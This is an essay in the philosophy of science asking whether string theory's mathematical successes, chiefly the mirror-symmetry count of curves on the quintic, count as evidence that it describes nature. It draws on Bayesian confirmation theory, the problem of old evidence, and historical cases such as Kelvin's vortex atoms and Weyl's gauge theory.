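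But Quine's argument begins with an experiment that supports a theory and a piece of mathematics together, not with support between the two. Reversing it gives only the uncontroversial result that the theory and the mathematics together make the experiment's outcome more likely. An observation can also support a combination of two claims without connecting them. Suppose that someone draws a card from a shuffled pack and reports that it is red. This doubles the probability of the combined claim that the card is a heart and it is raining in Lima. But the report is not evidence about the weather, and learning that it is raining in Lima would not make the card more likely to be a heart. So holism alone is not enough for Rickles's argument, which needs a direct connection between the theorem and the theory.

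He mentions one such connection himself. A world cannot contain a contradiction, so a proof that string theory is inconsistent would show that it doesn't describe ours. If failing a test would lower a theory's probability, passing the test has to raise it, at least a little. The first computer count put the number of cubics at 2.68 billion. If that had been correct, physicists would have had to find a mistake in the mirror argument or start to doubt the theory behind it. But consistency is weak support, because every consistent theory has it, including theories of worlds quite unlike ours.

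Boyce, in *Mathematical Application and the No Confirmation Thesis*, attacks the argument that Rickles inverts. He starts from Hartry Field's idea that good mathematics is *conservative*, meaning that adding it to a set of purely physical statements never yields a physical conclusion that those statements did not already imply. For example, if there are two apples in the bowl, three on the table and no others, we can quickly conclude by arithmetic that there are five, but we could reach the same conclusion by logic alone, without mentioning numbers as objects. Boyce then argues that an observation can support a mathematical statement only if the statement leads us to expect something we would not otherwise have expected, which it can do only by adding a physical consequence to what we already believe. Since conservative mathematics adds none, he concludes that no observation supports it.

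If Boyce is right, experiments never support pure mathematics, so Rickles has no Quinean argument to invert. Rickles's conclusion might still be true, since the connection through consistency doesn't depend on Quine.

Combining Quine with the no-miracles argument creates a smaller tension. Followers of Quine are usually naturalists, who think that philosophers should use no methods that scientists would reject. Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, points out that scientists seldom accept an explanation that neither predicts anything new nor unifies what they already know, and that realism does neither when offered as an explanation of the success of science. This is a better objection to realism in general than to Rickles, because his explanation is string theory itself, which, whatever its faults, does unify what physicists already know.

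### Is mathematics too isolated to be evidence?

One objection to using mathematical success as evidence for a physical theory is that numbers and geometrical spaces, if they exist at all, have no location and cause nothing, so facts about them can't be evidence about physical things. Rickles answers that this assumes Platonism, the view that mathematics describes a separate realm of abstract objects. One could instead follow John Stuart Mill, who thought the truths of arithmetic were very general laws of nature, or Imre Lakatos, who thought mathematical theories were as fallible as physical ones. Both views are unpopular, and Gottlob Frege complained that Mill had confused arithmetic with its applications.

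Rickles may not need them. Boyce reports a simpler reply from Mark Colyvan, that evidence doesn't require causal contact, since we have good evidence about regions of the universe so distant that no signal from them could ever have reached us. But astronomers infer what those regions are like from a theory that covers both them and the regions we can see. Rickles needs something that connects mathematics to physics in the same way, and his only candidate is the origin of the mathematics in physical principles.

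Elliott Sober objects that experiments do not test the mathematics that scientific theories share. When an experiment contradicts a theory's prediction, physicists blame the physical hypothesis or conclude that they applied the wrong mathematics, not that the mathematics is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober explains this by arguing that evidence supports a hypothesis only against its competitors. Competing scientific theories all use the same core of mathematics, so experiments that distinguish between them do not test that core, and a theory's experimental success should not count as evidence for it.

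Rickles replies that one can protect a physical theory in the same way. As long as the theory is consistent, we can say that it would have applied perfectly "if only the universe were put together in the right manner". This treats physics and mathematics alike, but Rickles thereby gives up what he set out to defend. The dispute is about whether string theory is right in our universe, and everyone can agree that it would be right in a suitable one.

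Sober's point is also a problem for the inverted argument. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, accept the number of cubics as readily as string theorists do, so the number cannot favour one theory over the other. The fact that string theorists found the number and their rivals did not might favour string theory, but that is a fact about how research went rather than a mathematical one.

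Penelope Maddy argues that if physics and mathematics supported each other, set theorists choosing new axioms would be "vitally interested" in quantum gravity, because their methods would depend on it. In practice, they ignore it. Rickles answers that set theorists are a poor sample. Geometers have learned a great deal from physics, including Yang–Mills theory (the basis of the standard model's forces) and mirror symmetry, and successful methods in one field tend to spread to the other.

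He is right about the influence, but the curve count also supports part of Maddy's view. Geometers accepted the physicists' formula only when they had counts and proofs of their own.

Maddy also doubts that a theory's success supports all of its claims equally. Physicists who study water waves often assume that the water is infinitely deep, and nobody takes their accurate results as evidence of infinite depth. The inverted argument faces the same problem. The successful calculation relied on an equivalence between two particular six-dimensional spaces, not on our universe having six extra dimensions, so it is hard to see why its success should support the claim that those dimensions exist.

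### Success by selection

Bas van Fraassen gives a Darwinian answer to the no-miracles argument. Species that failed to cope with their enemies no longer exist, he says, so we shouldn't ask why the mouse runs from its enemy. Scientists likewise discard theories that fail, so it is no wonder that the ones they keep are successful. Rickles calls this counter-argument "convincing" in a footnote but doesn't discuss it further, which is surprising in a paper that relies on the no-miracles argument.

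According to *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument*, the usual realist reply is that selection explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular one succeeds. Jarrett Leplin draws an analogy with Wimbledon, where a demanding tournament explains why the finalists are great players but not why these particular people play so well.

*The Coincidentalist Reply* rejects the demand for that further explanation, using the example of a company that supplies psychics. A customer secretly picks a three-digit number, and a psychic, Clara, names it correctly. The customer is impressed until he learns that 100,000 people guessed and the company passed on a correct answer. About 100 of them would have been right by luck. The customer has no further reason to believe in Clara's powers, even though nothing explains why Clara in particular guessed correctly.

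String theory's success in mathematics may have a similar explanation. Without decisive experiments, researchers stay with a theory of quantum gravity partly because it has interesting problems they can solve. A theory that has survived for decades under those conditions is likely to be mathematically fertile, whether or not it is true. People also mention the conjectures that worked more often than the ones that didn't. Rickles does not say how many of string theory's mathematical conjectures failed, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

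Selection cannot explain away the curve count, because the formula works at every degree and is now a theorem. The proof shows that the formula's success is not a coincidence, without requiring anything to be true of the physical world. That leaves Rickles to explain how thinking about strings led people to the theorem.

### Does a theorem count as a prediction?

In the traditional sense, a theory *predicts* a fact if nobody had established that fact when the theory was proposed, and *accommodates* it otherwise. Many people find predictions more impressive, since people can adjust a theory to fit known facts. William Whewell thought a theory could not correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

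The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why prediction might matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, gets the first 99 right and also has heads for the last. Both forecasts fit the same data, but we would trust the second person far more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in $6\times10^{29}$, so that person probably has a reliable method.

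Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact new. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, distinguishes three main accounts, and the curve count does fairly well on each. On the temporal account, the fact must be unknown when the theory appears. The number of cubics on the quintic passes this test, although the numbers of lines and conics were already known. On the heuristic account, the theory must not have been built to fit the fact. Even the number of lines, 2,875, is new in this sense, because nobody devised string theory to count curves. On the theoretical account, rival theories must not already explain the fact, and in 1991 there was no other general method for counting curves of higher degree.

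*Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that it makes no scientifically significant difference whether the theory or the evidence came first, even in Maher's example. But the curve count's novelty does not depend on that order, so Rickles can still reasonably call it an unforeseen success.

He goes further and says that string theory's mathematical predictions are testable, because people can check them by computer. He compares this to the use of simulations in the study of black holes and the strong force, which nobody considers disreputable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists use simulations of the strong force to work out what the theory implies, such as the mass of the proton, and then compare the result with measurements. The computer count of cubics checked one piece of mathematics against another. In Maher's terms, it was evidence that string theorists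 had a reliable method for finding facts about Calabi–Yau spaces. The dispute is about whether that method is also reliable for finding facts about nature.

Rickles's second defence is that accommodation can be worth more than people suppose. He follows the historian Stephen Brush, who argued that general relativity won wide acceptance before anyone measured the bending of starlight, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit that no other theory could explain. Similarly, string theory offers explanations of known facts that the established theories leave unexplained, such as the existence of three families of particles. But Brush and the philosopher Elie Zahar disagreed about whether Einstein had used Mercury's orbit as a target while constructing the theory. Brush thought he had. If Zahar is right that he hadn't, the orbit counts as a new fact on the heuristic account, and the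 example supports the view that new facts count for more than accommodated ones. Peter Lipton's contrary example is Halley's theory of comets, which fitted three known orbits but impressed people far more when a comet returned as predicted.

### How much Rickles claims

Rickles thinks mathematical fertility counts for less than a good experiment. He makes this point when discussing Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are knots in the ether, which was false but produced good mathematics. He treats fertility as one of five kinds of evidence for string theory, each "relatively weak" on its own. Another is the theory's ability to unify known physics. Darwin argued for natural selection in a comparable way, from the number of different facts it explained.

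Rickles also says he is defending the theory's credibility, not its truth. Nancy Cartwright and Roman Frigg had argued that string theory's progress in unification and explanation was not enough to justify believing it, since it made no testable predictions. Rickles accuses them of confusing how good a theory is with whether it is true. He concludes that string theory's virtues make it "perfectly rational" to work on it, and perhaps to give it more money than its competitors. This also runs two questions together, because a project can deserve funding without having become any more likely to be correct.

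In his abstract, Rickles concedes that one can escape the objections only "at a high (philosophical) price". He doesn't spell out that price, but his replies suggest that a reader who accepts his whole argument must also accept that experiments support pure mathematics, that support can also run from mathematics to physics, and possibly that mathematical truths are less independent of the physical world than Platonists believe.

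## Can a mathematical truth raise the probability of a claim about the world?

Rickles treats the curve count as evidence that string theory describes nature. Standard probability theory leaves no room for this. The number of cubics on a general quintic is the same in every possible world, so an ideal reasoner is certain of it from the start. If $P(M)=1$ for a mathematical truth $M$, then for any physical theory $T$

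$$P(T|M) = \frac{P(T\ \text{and}\ M)}{P(M)} = P(T)$$

and learning $M$ changes nothing.

Probability theory requires certainty about every mathematical truth. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace this requirement to the rule that a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, because a mathematical truth cannot be false. So if the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of that as of $1+1=2$.

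Another argument concerns betting. Suppose a geometer in 1991 gave the physicists' number a 20 per cent chance of being right. The geometer should then be willing to sell, for 20p, a ticket that pays £1 if it is right. Since the number is right as a matter of mathematics, that sale loses 80p in every possible world. Most Bayesians call a set of beliefs *coherent* only if it never leads to bets that are certain to lose, and treat coherence as the minimum standard of rationality. By that standard, the geometers who trusted the first computer count were irrational, which is absurd.

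To an ideal reasoner, the number the computer printed would have been evidence about the program and not about strings. Even if the printout was an event that was not certain in advance, such a reasoner would have known what a correct program must print. When Ellingsrud and Strømme's first program gave a different answer, the reasoner would have known at once that it had a bug.

### Learning what a theory implies

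Philosophers of science ran into the same difficulty with an empirical fact. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. This raised his confidence in the theory. Yet Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians apparently can't explain this increase, because everyone was already certain of the orbit, and conditioning on something already certain leaves all probabilities unchanged. This is called the *problem of old evidence*.

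Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, answers that Einstein's new information was that his theory implied the orbit. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen this as soon as he wrote the theory down, so the problem arises from treating scientists as logically omniscient. Garber sees no reason to do so. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

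Garber's repair starts from a modest view of the purpose of Bayesian methods. He compares them to a pocket calculator that a scientist uses on one problem at a time, not to a robot equipped with the whole language of science. For each problem, the scientist lists a few sentences, such as the hypothesis $h$, the evidence $e$ and "$h$ implies $e$", and treats each as a single unit, ignoring its internal structure. The "possible worlds" are then the ways of marking these sentences true or false. Since "$h$ implies $e$" is false in some of them, a coherent person can be unsure of it. Garber adds only one requirement, that anyone certain of both $h$ and "$h$ implies $e$" must also be certain of $e$. He proves that a coherent person who meets it can still be unsure whether one sentence implies another.

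He then shows how old evidence could help. Suppose that $e$ is certain, that $h$ and "$h$ implies $e$" each have probability 0.4, and that the probability of both is 0.3. Learning that $h$ implies $e$ then raises the probability of $h$ from 0.4 to $0.3/0.4$, or 0.75.

However, the rise depends on the 0.3. If we change it to 0.1 and keep the other probabilities the same, Garber's rules are still satisfied, but the same discovery *lowers* the probability of $h$ from 0.4 to 0.25. Garber has shown that learning a logical truth can support a theory, but he hasn't shown when it should. He leaves it to historians to check whether his account fits Einstein, Newton and Copernicus.

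Sprenger, in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014), tries to say when. He imagines a scientist who understands the theory but does not know every observation that anyone has made, and he proves that discovering the implication supports the theory if three conditions hold:

- If the theory is true and implies the observation, the observation is certain.
- If the theory is true but does not imply the observation, the observation is not too probable.
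- If the theory is false, discovering that it implies the observation leaves the observation exactly as probable as before.

To defend the last condition, he describes a man called Steven who had to cancel a ski trip. Steven says that if he were going, he would buy a new winter jacket. His remark gives us no reason to change our minds about whether he will buy one anyway.

The condition seems to hold for Steven and for Mercury, but it fails for the curve count. Even if string theory is false as a description of nature, learning that its equations yield 317,206,375 should make us more confident that the quintic contains that many cubics, because the equations may still be good mathematics. So Sprenger's theorem does not show that the curve count supports string theory.

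Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed another solution in 2015. Like Sprenger's, it covers theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that both solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated, and Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that no solution of Garber's type can work. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, report that philosophers regard none of the existing solutions as definitive. They suggest that a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the *only* way to account for the known evidence. If we applied that test to mathematics, the curve count would give string theory little support, because mathematicians later proved the formula without using strings.

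Howson had earlier proposed asking how much the evidence would raise our confidence if we did not already have that evidence. This may work for Mercury, since we can imagine that nobody had measured its orbit. An ideal reasoner cannot set aside a theorem this way, because the theorem follows from whatever beliefs remain.

Even a perfect solution to the problem of old evidence would not be enough to support Rickles's argument. Einstein's calculation connected his theory to something astronomers had observed, while the curve count involves no such observation. Garber's account lets us be unsure about the mathematics, but it does not connect the mathematics to an observation.

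### Betting on theorems

Garber also doesn't say how confident we should be in a mathematical claim before anyone has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues try to answer this with an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability a reasoner gives the statement. A slow process proves theorems one by one as trading continues. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader using a reasonably fast method of calculation can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss.

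The physicists' whole-number check from 1991 shows how this works. It involves a series of statements of the form "dividing by $d^3$ at degree $d$ leaves no remainder", each of which a long enough calculation can settle. If all the statements were true but their prices stayed low, a trader could keep buying the next one and make unlimited profits. The prices must therefore approach \$1 before anyone has worked out the cases. This is a defensible version of the physicists' reasoning, and it requires neither a proof nor logical omniscience.

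*Logical Induction* also contains an algorithm that meets the standard. We can't use it to work out how confident a geometer should have been in 1991, because it is far too slow and there is no useful limit on how long its probabilities take to become sensible. More importantly, the theory covers only uncertainty about logic and mathematics. It can explain why a run of successes should make us trust the mirror formula at the next degree, but to support a claim about nature, we also need to know how the formula and the claim are related.

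### Which claim gains?

It helps to separate three statements:

- $E$: the surprising mathematical result checks out.
- $C$: string theory's formalism is sound mathematics, meaning that its methods reliably lead to correct results.
- $W$: string theory describes our world.

Assume that $W$ implies $C$, which is reasonable only if "sound" does not mean "rigorous". Polchinski (2006) points out in *Guest Blogger* that physicists rely more on calculation and cross-checking than on proof, and that quantum field theory underlies the standard model although it is very hard to make rigorous. A theory can therefore describe nature before mathematicians have made it rigorous.

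Assume also that $E$ bears on $W$ only through $C$, meaning that once we know the formalism is sound, learning whether it also describes our world would not change the probability of $E$. This seems natural for the curve count, since the quintic contains the same curves either way.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let $P(W)=0.1$, $P(E|C)=0.9$ and $P(E|\neg C)=0.1$, and suppose that the formalism has an even chance of being sound if string theory does not describe our world, so that $P(C|\neg W)=0.5$. Then

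$$P(C) = 0.1 + 0.9\times0.5 = 0.55$$

$$P(E) = 0.55\times0.9 + 0.45\times0.1 = 0.54$$

$$P(W|E) = \frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.54} \approx 0.167$$

The success raises the probability of $C$ from 0.55 to about 0.92, but that of $W$ only from 0.1 to 0.167. Now suppose the formalism would very probably be sound even if $W$ were false, with $P(C|\neg W)=0.95$. Then $P(E)=0.864$, and the probability of $W$ rises only to 0.104.

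More successes of the same kind don't help much. Since $W$ cannot be true unless $C$ is,

$$P(W|E) = P(W|C)\,P(C|E)$$

The last factor can never exceed 1, so even complete certainty that the mathematics is sound leaves $W$ at no more than

$$P(W|C) = \frac{P(W)}{P(W)+P(\neg W)\,P(C|\neg W)}$$

The table shows how quickly $W$ rises from 0.1 toward this ceiling. We assume that, once we know whether the formalism is sound, one success does not affect the probability of another.

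| $P(C\mid\neg W)$ | $W$ after one success | $W$ after two | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| 0.95 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The ceiling exists because mathematical success can at most show that string theory's mathematics is sound, not that it describes our world. Imagine 1,000 equally likely possibilities. In the middle row of the table, string theory describes our world in 100 of them, is sound but wrong about our world in 450, and is unsound in the other 450. Eliminating every unsound possibility would raise the theory's probability from 100 in 1,000 to 100 in 550, and further curve counts could not raise it any higher.

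An ideal reasoner who knew all of mathematics would already know whether the formalism was sound. If it was, $P(C|\neg W)$ would be 1 and the ceiling would equal $P(W)$, so the probability could not rise. For the rest of us, mathematical success can raise the probability that string theory describes nature only to the extent that we doubted its mathematics was sound.

Rickles can accept all of this and still be right that the curve count makes string theory more credible in the weak Bayesian sense. Its credibility rises whenever $P(C|\neg W)$ is below 1. But the rise is large, as in the top row of the table, only if we think a theory like this would almost never be mathematically sound unless it were true of our world. That is hard to believe, because physicists' reasoning about strings on the quintic was sound enough to count its curves even though the quintic is not a candidate for our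 own extra dimensions.

### A tool or a theory of nature?

Physicists have long argued about something very close to $P(C|\neg W)$. Ritson's *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-Empirical Physics* distinguishes string theory as a candidate theory of quantum gravity from string theory as a set of techniques for solving other problems. Physicists have used those techniques to study superconductors and quark–gluon plasma, the very hot matter that forms when heavy nuclei collide.

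Hardly anyone denies that string theory's techniques are useful. In 2010 the string theorist Andrew Strominger gave the theory an A for inspiring pure mathematics and a B for inspiring other areas of physics. He predicted that people would accept the grades but disagree about whether the theory had passed. Ritson quotes the blogs of Luboš Motl, a fierce supporter of string theory, and Peter Woit, a fierce critic, both of whom agreed with him. Motl took the grades as a reason to continue with string theory, while Woit took them as a reason to try other ideas.

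Woit argued about the same issue with Matt Strassler, a quantum field theorist who wrote on his blog in September 2013 that the LHC would not come close to ruling out string theory. Woit objected in the comments, and Strassler (2013), in *Am I Misleading You About String Theory?*, quotes Woit's accusation that he was "refusing to distinguish between two completely different technical issues". According to Ritson, Woit complained that Strassler presented progress with string theory as a tool as if it were progress towards a unified theory of nature. Woit thought the applications tested an approximation scheme, not a theory.

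Strassler (2013), in *quantum field theory string theory and predictions*, replied that if such sweeping criticism were right, it would be a mystery why string theory was so helpful to people like him. He also thought Woit overstated how easily quantum field theory yields predictions. Quantum field theory in general does not predict how protons scatter, and a physicist first has to choose a particular version of it. Woit, in *Isn’t string theory just as predictive as quantum field theory?*, calls this kind of comparison sophistry, because physicists have chosen a version, the standard model, which has passed many precise tests.

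Strassler is right that the usefulness of string theory needs an explanation, but $C$ explains it without $W$. He wrote that physicists learn about the real world "by studying imaginary particles and forces". If string methods help with a plasma of quarks even though the strings in the calculation are imaginary, the methods can evidently work without describing what the world is made of. This is a reason to set $P(C|\neg W)$ high, which lowers the ceiling. So the more widely string theory succeeds as a tool, the weaker the evidence its soundness can provide that it is the right theory of nature.

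Rickles comes close to this point in a footnote. He suggests that successful predictions about plasmas and superconductors might "weakly confirm" string theory, although they depend mainly on two more general ideas: symmetry under changes of scale, and the holographic principle, according to which a theory on the boundary of a region can describe everything inside it. String theory implies both, so their success counts in its favour. But other theories could include them too, and the predictions again support string theory only by supporting a claim much weaker than $W$.

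Rovelli, whom Ritson also quotes, thinks that the applications "in no way" support string theory as an account of the fundamental forces. So many people have worked on it for so long, he argues, that it would be strange if their techniques had turned out to be useless. He therefore thinks $E$ was likely whatever the truth about strings. If we raise $P(E|\neg C)$ from 0.1 to 0.6 in the first illustration, a success raises the probability of $W$ from 0.1 to only 0.118. This small rise fits Rovelli's instinct, but it means that "in no way" is too strong.

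The string theorist Clifford Johnson is more careful. He thinks that using string theory in many areas teaches physicists what the theory can and cannot do, which will help if it turns out to describe quantum gravity. He calls the theory "promising" because it has made progress on so many problems, but admits that nobody knows whether any of it has to do with our world. He allows that string theory might be a successful theory of quantum gravity without describing quantum gravity in our universe.

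Other defenders don't clearly distinguish sound mathematics from truth about the world. Dawid, in a passage that Ritson quotes, writes that so much delicate coherence would look like a miracle if the theory's basic principle were "entirely misguided". That may be so, but a principle that leads to sound mathematics is not entirely misguided, even if it is wrong about our world. Polchinski reports that string theorists have a strong sense of discovering something rather than inventing it, but mathematicians often feel the same way about mathematics.

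### What it would take to pass the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the assumption that $E$ bears on $W$ only through $C$. A success can get past the ceiling only if it rules out some of the possibilities in which string theory is sound but wrong about our world.

One calculation may do some of this. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found a formula for the entropy of a black hole, which should reflect how many microscopic states the black hole can have. In 1996 Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count those states for a special class of five-dimensional black holes and got the same answer. Ritson quotes the physicist Aaron Bergman, who called this a striking confirmation that string theory "really is a theory of quantum gravity".

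That claim is stronger than $C$ but weaker than $W$. Suppose string theory is a consistent theory of quantum gravity for some other world in only 150 of the 450 sound but wrong possibilities in the first illustration. If we were sure it was a theory of quantum gravity, 250 possibilities would remain, and the probability of $W$ would rise to $100/250$, or 0.4.

The entropy calculation does not make us that sure. It covers special black holes unlike any that astronomers have found. Rovelli adds that loop quantum gravity has had partial success with the same formula, so the result does not clearly favour string theory over its rival. No one has observed the radiation that Hawking predicted, as the philosopher Erik Curiel points out, so the calculation agrees with an expectation rather than a measurement.

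The curve count has nothing to do with gravity, so any support it gives $W$ would have to come instead from the fact that physicists *reached* the number by thinking about strings. Suppose sound theories that describe our world are more mathematically fertile than sound theories that don't. Then $E$ would be more probable if $W$ were true, even for someone who already knew the formalism was sound.

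We can see the effect by changing one number in the first illustration. Let the probability of $E$ stay at 0.9 if string theory describes our world, but fall to 0.3 if it is sound and describes some other world. Then $P(E|\neg W)=0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.1=0.2$, and

$$P(W|E) = \frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2} \approx 0.333$$

which is well above the old ceiling of 0.182. A small difference in fertility would not be enough. With these numbers, a single success takes $W$ past the old ceiling only if the 0.3 is replaced by something below 0.8.

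Woit (2001), in *A critical evaluation of string theory*, gives a reason to doubt that a theory is more likely to lead to new mathematics if it is true. He grants that mirror symmetry has been very fruitful in geometry, but says that the mathematically interesting parts of string theory have been "pretty much orthogonal" to the parts meant to connect with the real world. Rickles would reply that physical principles led to the mathematics. But those principles could also hold in worlds unlike ours. Rickles needs evidence that they lead to new mathematics more often when the theory built on them is true, and he does not compare the records of true and false theories.

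## Do theories that produce good mathematics tend to be true?

We have to look at history to find out whether true theories are more fertile than false ones. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that only history can justify a non-empirical standard for judging theories. Lord Kelvin's theory of atoms, which Rickles himself discusses, is an awkward case for him because it was false but gave rise to knot theory, which is still an active branch of mathematics.

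### Atoms as knots in the ether

In February 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortices in a perfect fluid that fills all space. Physicists generally took this fluid to be the ether, the medium in which they believed light travelled. Kelvin's idea came from a theorem that the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858. It states that in a fluid without friction a vortex, or thread of whirling fluid, lasts for ever and either closes into a loop or ends at the fluid's boundary. Kelvin was reminded of the theorem in January 1867, when his friend the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed him smoke rings in Edinburgh.

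In *The Vortex Atom*, the historian of science Helge Kragh (2002) explains why vortex atoms appealed to Kelvin. Kelvin disliked the chemists' hard, indivisible atoms because calling an atom permanent did not explain why it was, whereas the laws of motion would make a vortex permanent. One vortex can never cut through another, so each kind of knot or link would keep its form and could be a different chemical element. Vortices also vibrate at definite frequencies, which might explain why each element emits light of particular colours. Sodium emits two nearly identical shades of yellow, so Kelvin suggested that its atom might consist of two similar rings, linked as in a chain.

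Tait reasoned that simple vortices have few vibrations in the range of visible light, so the elements with many spectral lines had to be complicated knots. But then, he asked, "What has become of all the simpler vortex atoms?" In 1876 he began listing knots by the number of crossings in their simplest drawing, to find out how many forms were available. Leaving aside mirror images and knots that combine simpler ones, there is one knot with three crossings, one with four, two with five, three with six and seven with seven. Tait published two more papers on knots in 1884 and 1885, and Kragh notes that neither mentions vortex atoms. *Introduction to Quantum Matter* (2011) credits Tait's tables with founding a field that still flourishes, although the atomic theory behind them was "wide of the mark".

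The theory was less successful as physics. Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists should reject it at once if it proved unable to explain gravity. Kragh (2017), in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, points out that nobody derived gravity from vortices or showed that it was impossible to do so. Kelvin thought God must have set the vortices in motion, and *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (2019) objects that God would have had to make at least 63 different kinds, so the theory was less economical than its supporters claimed. In 1883 the physicist William Hicks introduced vortices with hollow cores, which could vibrate in so many ways that they could reproduce almost any spectrum. This made the theory harder to refute but removed the simplicity that had made it attractive.

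More than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists worked on vortices, but by about 1890 most researchers, including Kelvin, had given up on vortex atoms. They seem to have done so because the theory wasn't making progress, not because it had failed a test. *Kelvin knots in superconducting state* (2018) states that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley falsified the theory when their 1887 experiment failed to detect the ether. But Michelson himself thought that the theory "ought to be true even if it is not", and Hicks still considered it by far the best candidate for an ultimate theory in 1895.

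### Smolin's counterexample

The physicist Lee Smolin, who once worked on string theory and became one of its best-known critics, uses this history in his 2006 book *The Trouble with Physics*. According to Rickles, Smolin argues that if producing good mathematics were a sign that a theory is true, the success of knot theory would be evidence that atoms are knotted bits of ether. Rickles makes three replies.

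He first says that fertility counts for less than a good experiment. Logically, this is enough to answer Smolin, because one fertile but false theory does not show that fertility is worthless as evidence. But the reply is little help in practice, because an experiment can outweigh fertility only after someone has done it. In 1885 nobody had done a decisive experiment on vortex atoms. Kelvin's supporters were then in much the same position as string theorists are now, and to the extent that knot theory encouraged them, it misled them.

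Rickles also argues that physicists would not have taken vortex atoms seriously for 20 years unless the theory had been "on to something", as Newton's theory of gravity was. The comparison is too generous to vortex theory, because Newton's theory predicts the motions of the planets very accurately, whereas vortex theory, as Kragh describes it, had no quantitative successes and only some suggestive qualitative ones. People liked it largely because it was pure and contained no arbitrary assumptions. The physicist Oliver Lodge said one might almost dare to say that it "deserves to be true". Rickles's argument also assumes that physicists' confidence is a good guide to the truth, which is what he and Smolin disagree about in the case of string theory.

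Rickles's remaining reply is that knots are still important in physics, for example in the study of condensed matter and in quantum gravity. That is true, but they are not important as atoms, which is what Kelvin proposed. *Kelvin knots in superconducting state* reports that in 2018 nobody knew of a physical example of the stable, particle-like knots that Kelvin needed. Vortex loops and knots usually collapse because smaller ones have less energy, although the paper predicts that stable ones should exist in certain superconductors. Kelvin's idea survived as what Rickles calls a "widely applicable piece of representational machinery". If the same happens to string theory, it will be a useful tool but false as a theory of nature.

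Some string theorists have already considered that possibility. Duff (2011), in *String and M-theory*, writes that the applications to mathematics and other areas of physics make the work worthwhile whether or not it leads to a theory of everything. Emam (2008), in *So what will you do if string theory is wrong?*, suggests that string theory could survive complete falsification as a discipline separate from both physics and mathematics. Tait and Balfour Stewart similarly wrote in 1881 that even if vortex atoms did not exist, the idea might be "very valuable" for improving mathematical methods.

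Rickles accepts Smolin's conclusion but denies that it is absurd. He thinks the growth of knot theory should have given people some reason to believe Kelvin's theory until weightier evidence came along. This is consistent, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. But whether mathematical fertility is good evidence then depends on how often fertile theories turn out to be false.

A better reply, which Rickles does not make, is that vortex theory gave Tait a reason to list knots but did not tell him what was on the list. He had to work that out by drawing, and according to *Topology and physics*, many of his results remained unproven and became known as the Tait conjectures. String theorists, by contrast, calculated the number of cubics on the quintic before any mathematician had got it right. Supplying correct answers is more impressive than suggesting interesting questions, so vortex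 atoms are not a close parallel to mirror symmetry. To answer this reply, Smolin would need a theory that supplied correct answers in mathematics and was wrong about our world.

### Theories that passed their tests

General relativity has passed many precise tests and has also produced good mathematics. Bernhard Riemann had developed the basic ideas of its geometry some sixty years earlier, but the theory led to new mathematics almost immediately. In 1917 Tullio Levi-Civita worked out what it means to carry an arrow across a curved space without turning it, which is now a basic idea in geometry. Physical reasoning also pointed to a correct theorem. Physicists expected that the total mass of an isolated system could never be negative, provided that its matter has no negative energy. This can be stated as a claim in pure geometry, and Richard Schoen and Shing-Tung Yau proved it in 1979.

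Hermann Weyl's attempt to extend general relativity is harder to classify. In Einstein's theory, an arrow carried around a closed path can come back pointing in a different direction. In 1918 Weyl proposed that its length could change too, and that the electromagnetic potential $A$ determines by how much. A length $\ell$ would change according to

$$\ell \;\to\; \ell\, e^{\gamma\int A}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and the integral runs along the path. This would have unified gravity with electromagnetism in a single geometry. Einstein admired the theory but immediately saw that it could not be right. The sizes of atoms, and so the frequencies of the light they emit, would depend on where the atoms had been. Two hydrogen atoms with different histories would emit different colours, and in fact all hydrogen atoms emit the same ones.

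About ten years later, physicists realised that Weyl's formula works if it applies to something else. In quantum mechanics a wave $\psi$ describes a particle such as an electron. For a particle of charge $q$, the potential changes the wave according to

$$\psi \;\to\; \psi\, e^{\,i(q/\hbar)\int A}$$

The $i$ in the exponent means that the wave's size stays the same and only its phase, which is how far it has got through its cycle, changes. Weyl presented the corrected idea in 1929, and physicists still call theories of this kind gauge theories, after the measuring gauges of the version that failed. Weyl's theory was false as he first proposed it, but it contained an idea that turned out to be right. String theorists can hope for something similar, since their theory has already failed once, as an account of hadrons.

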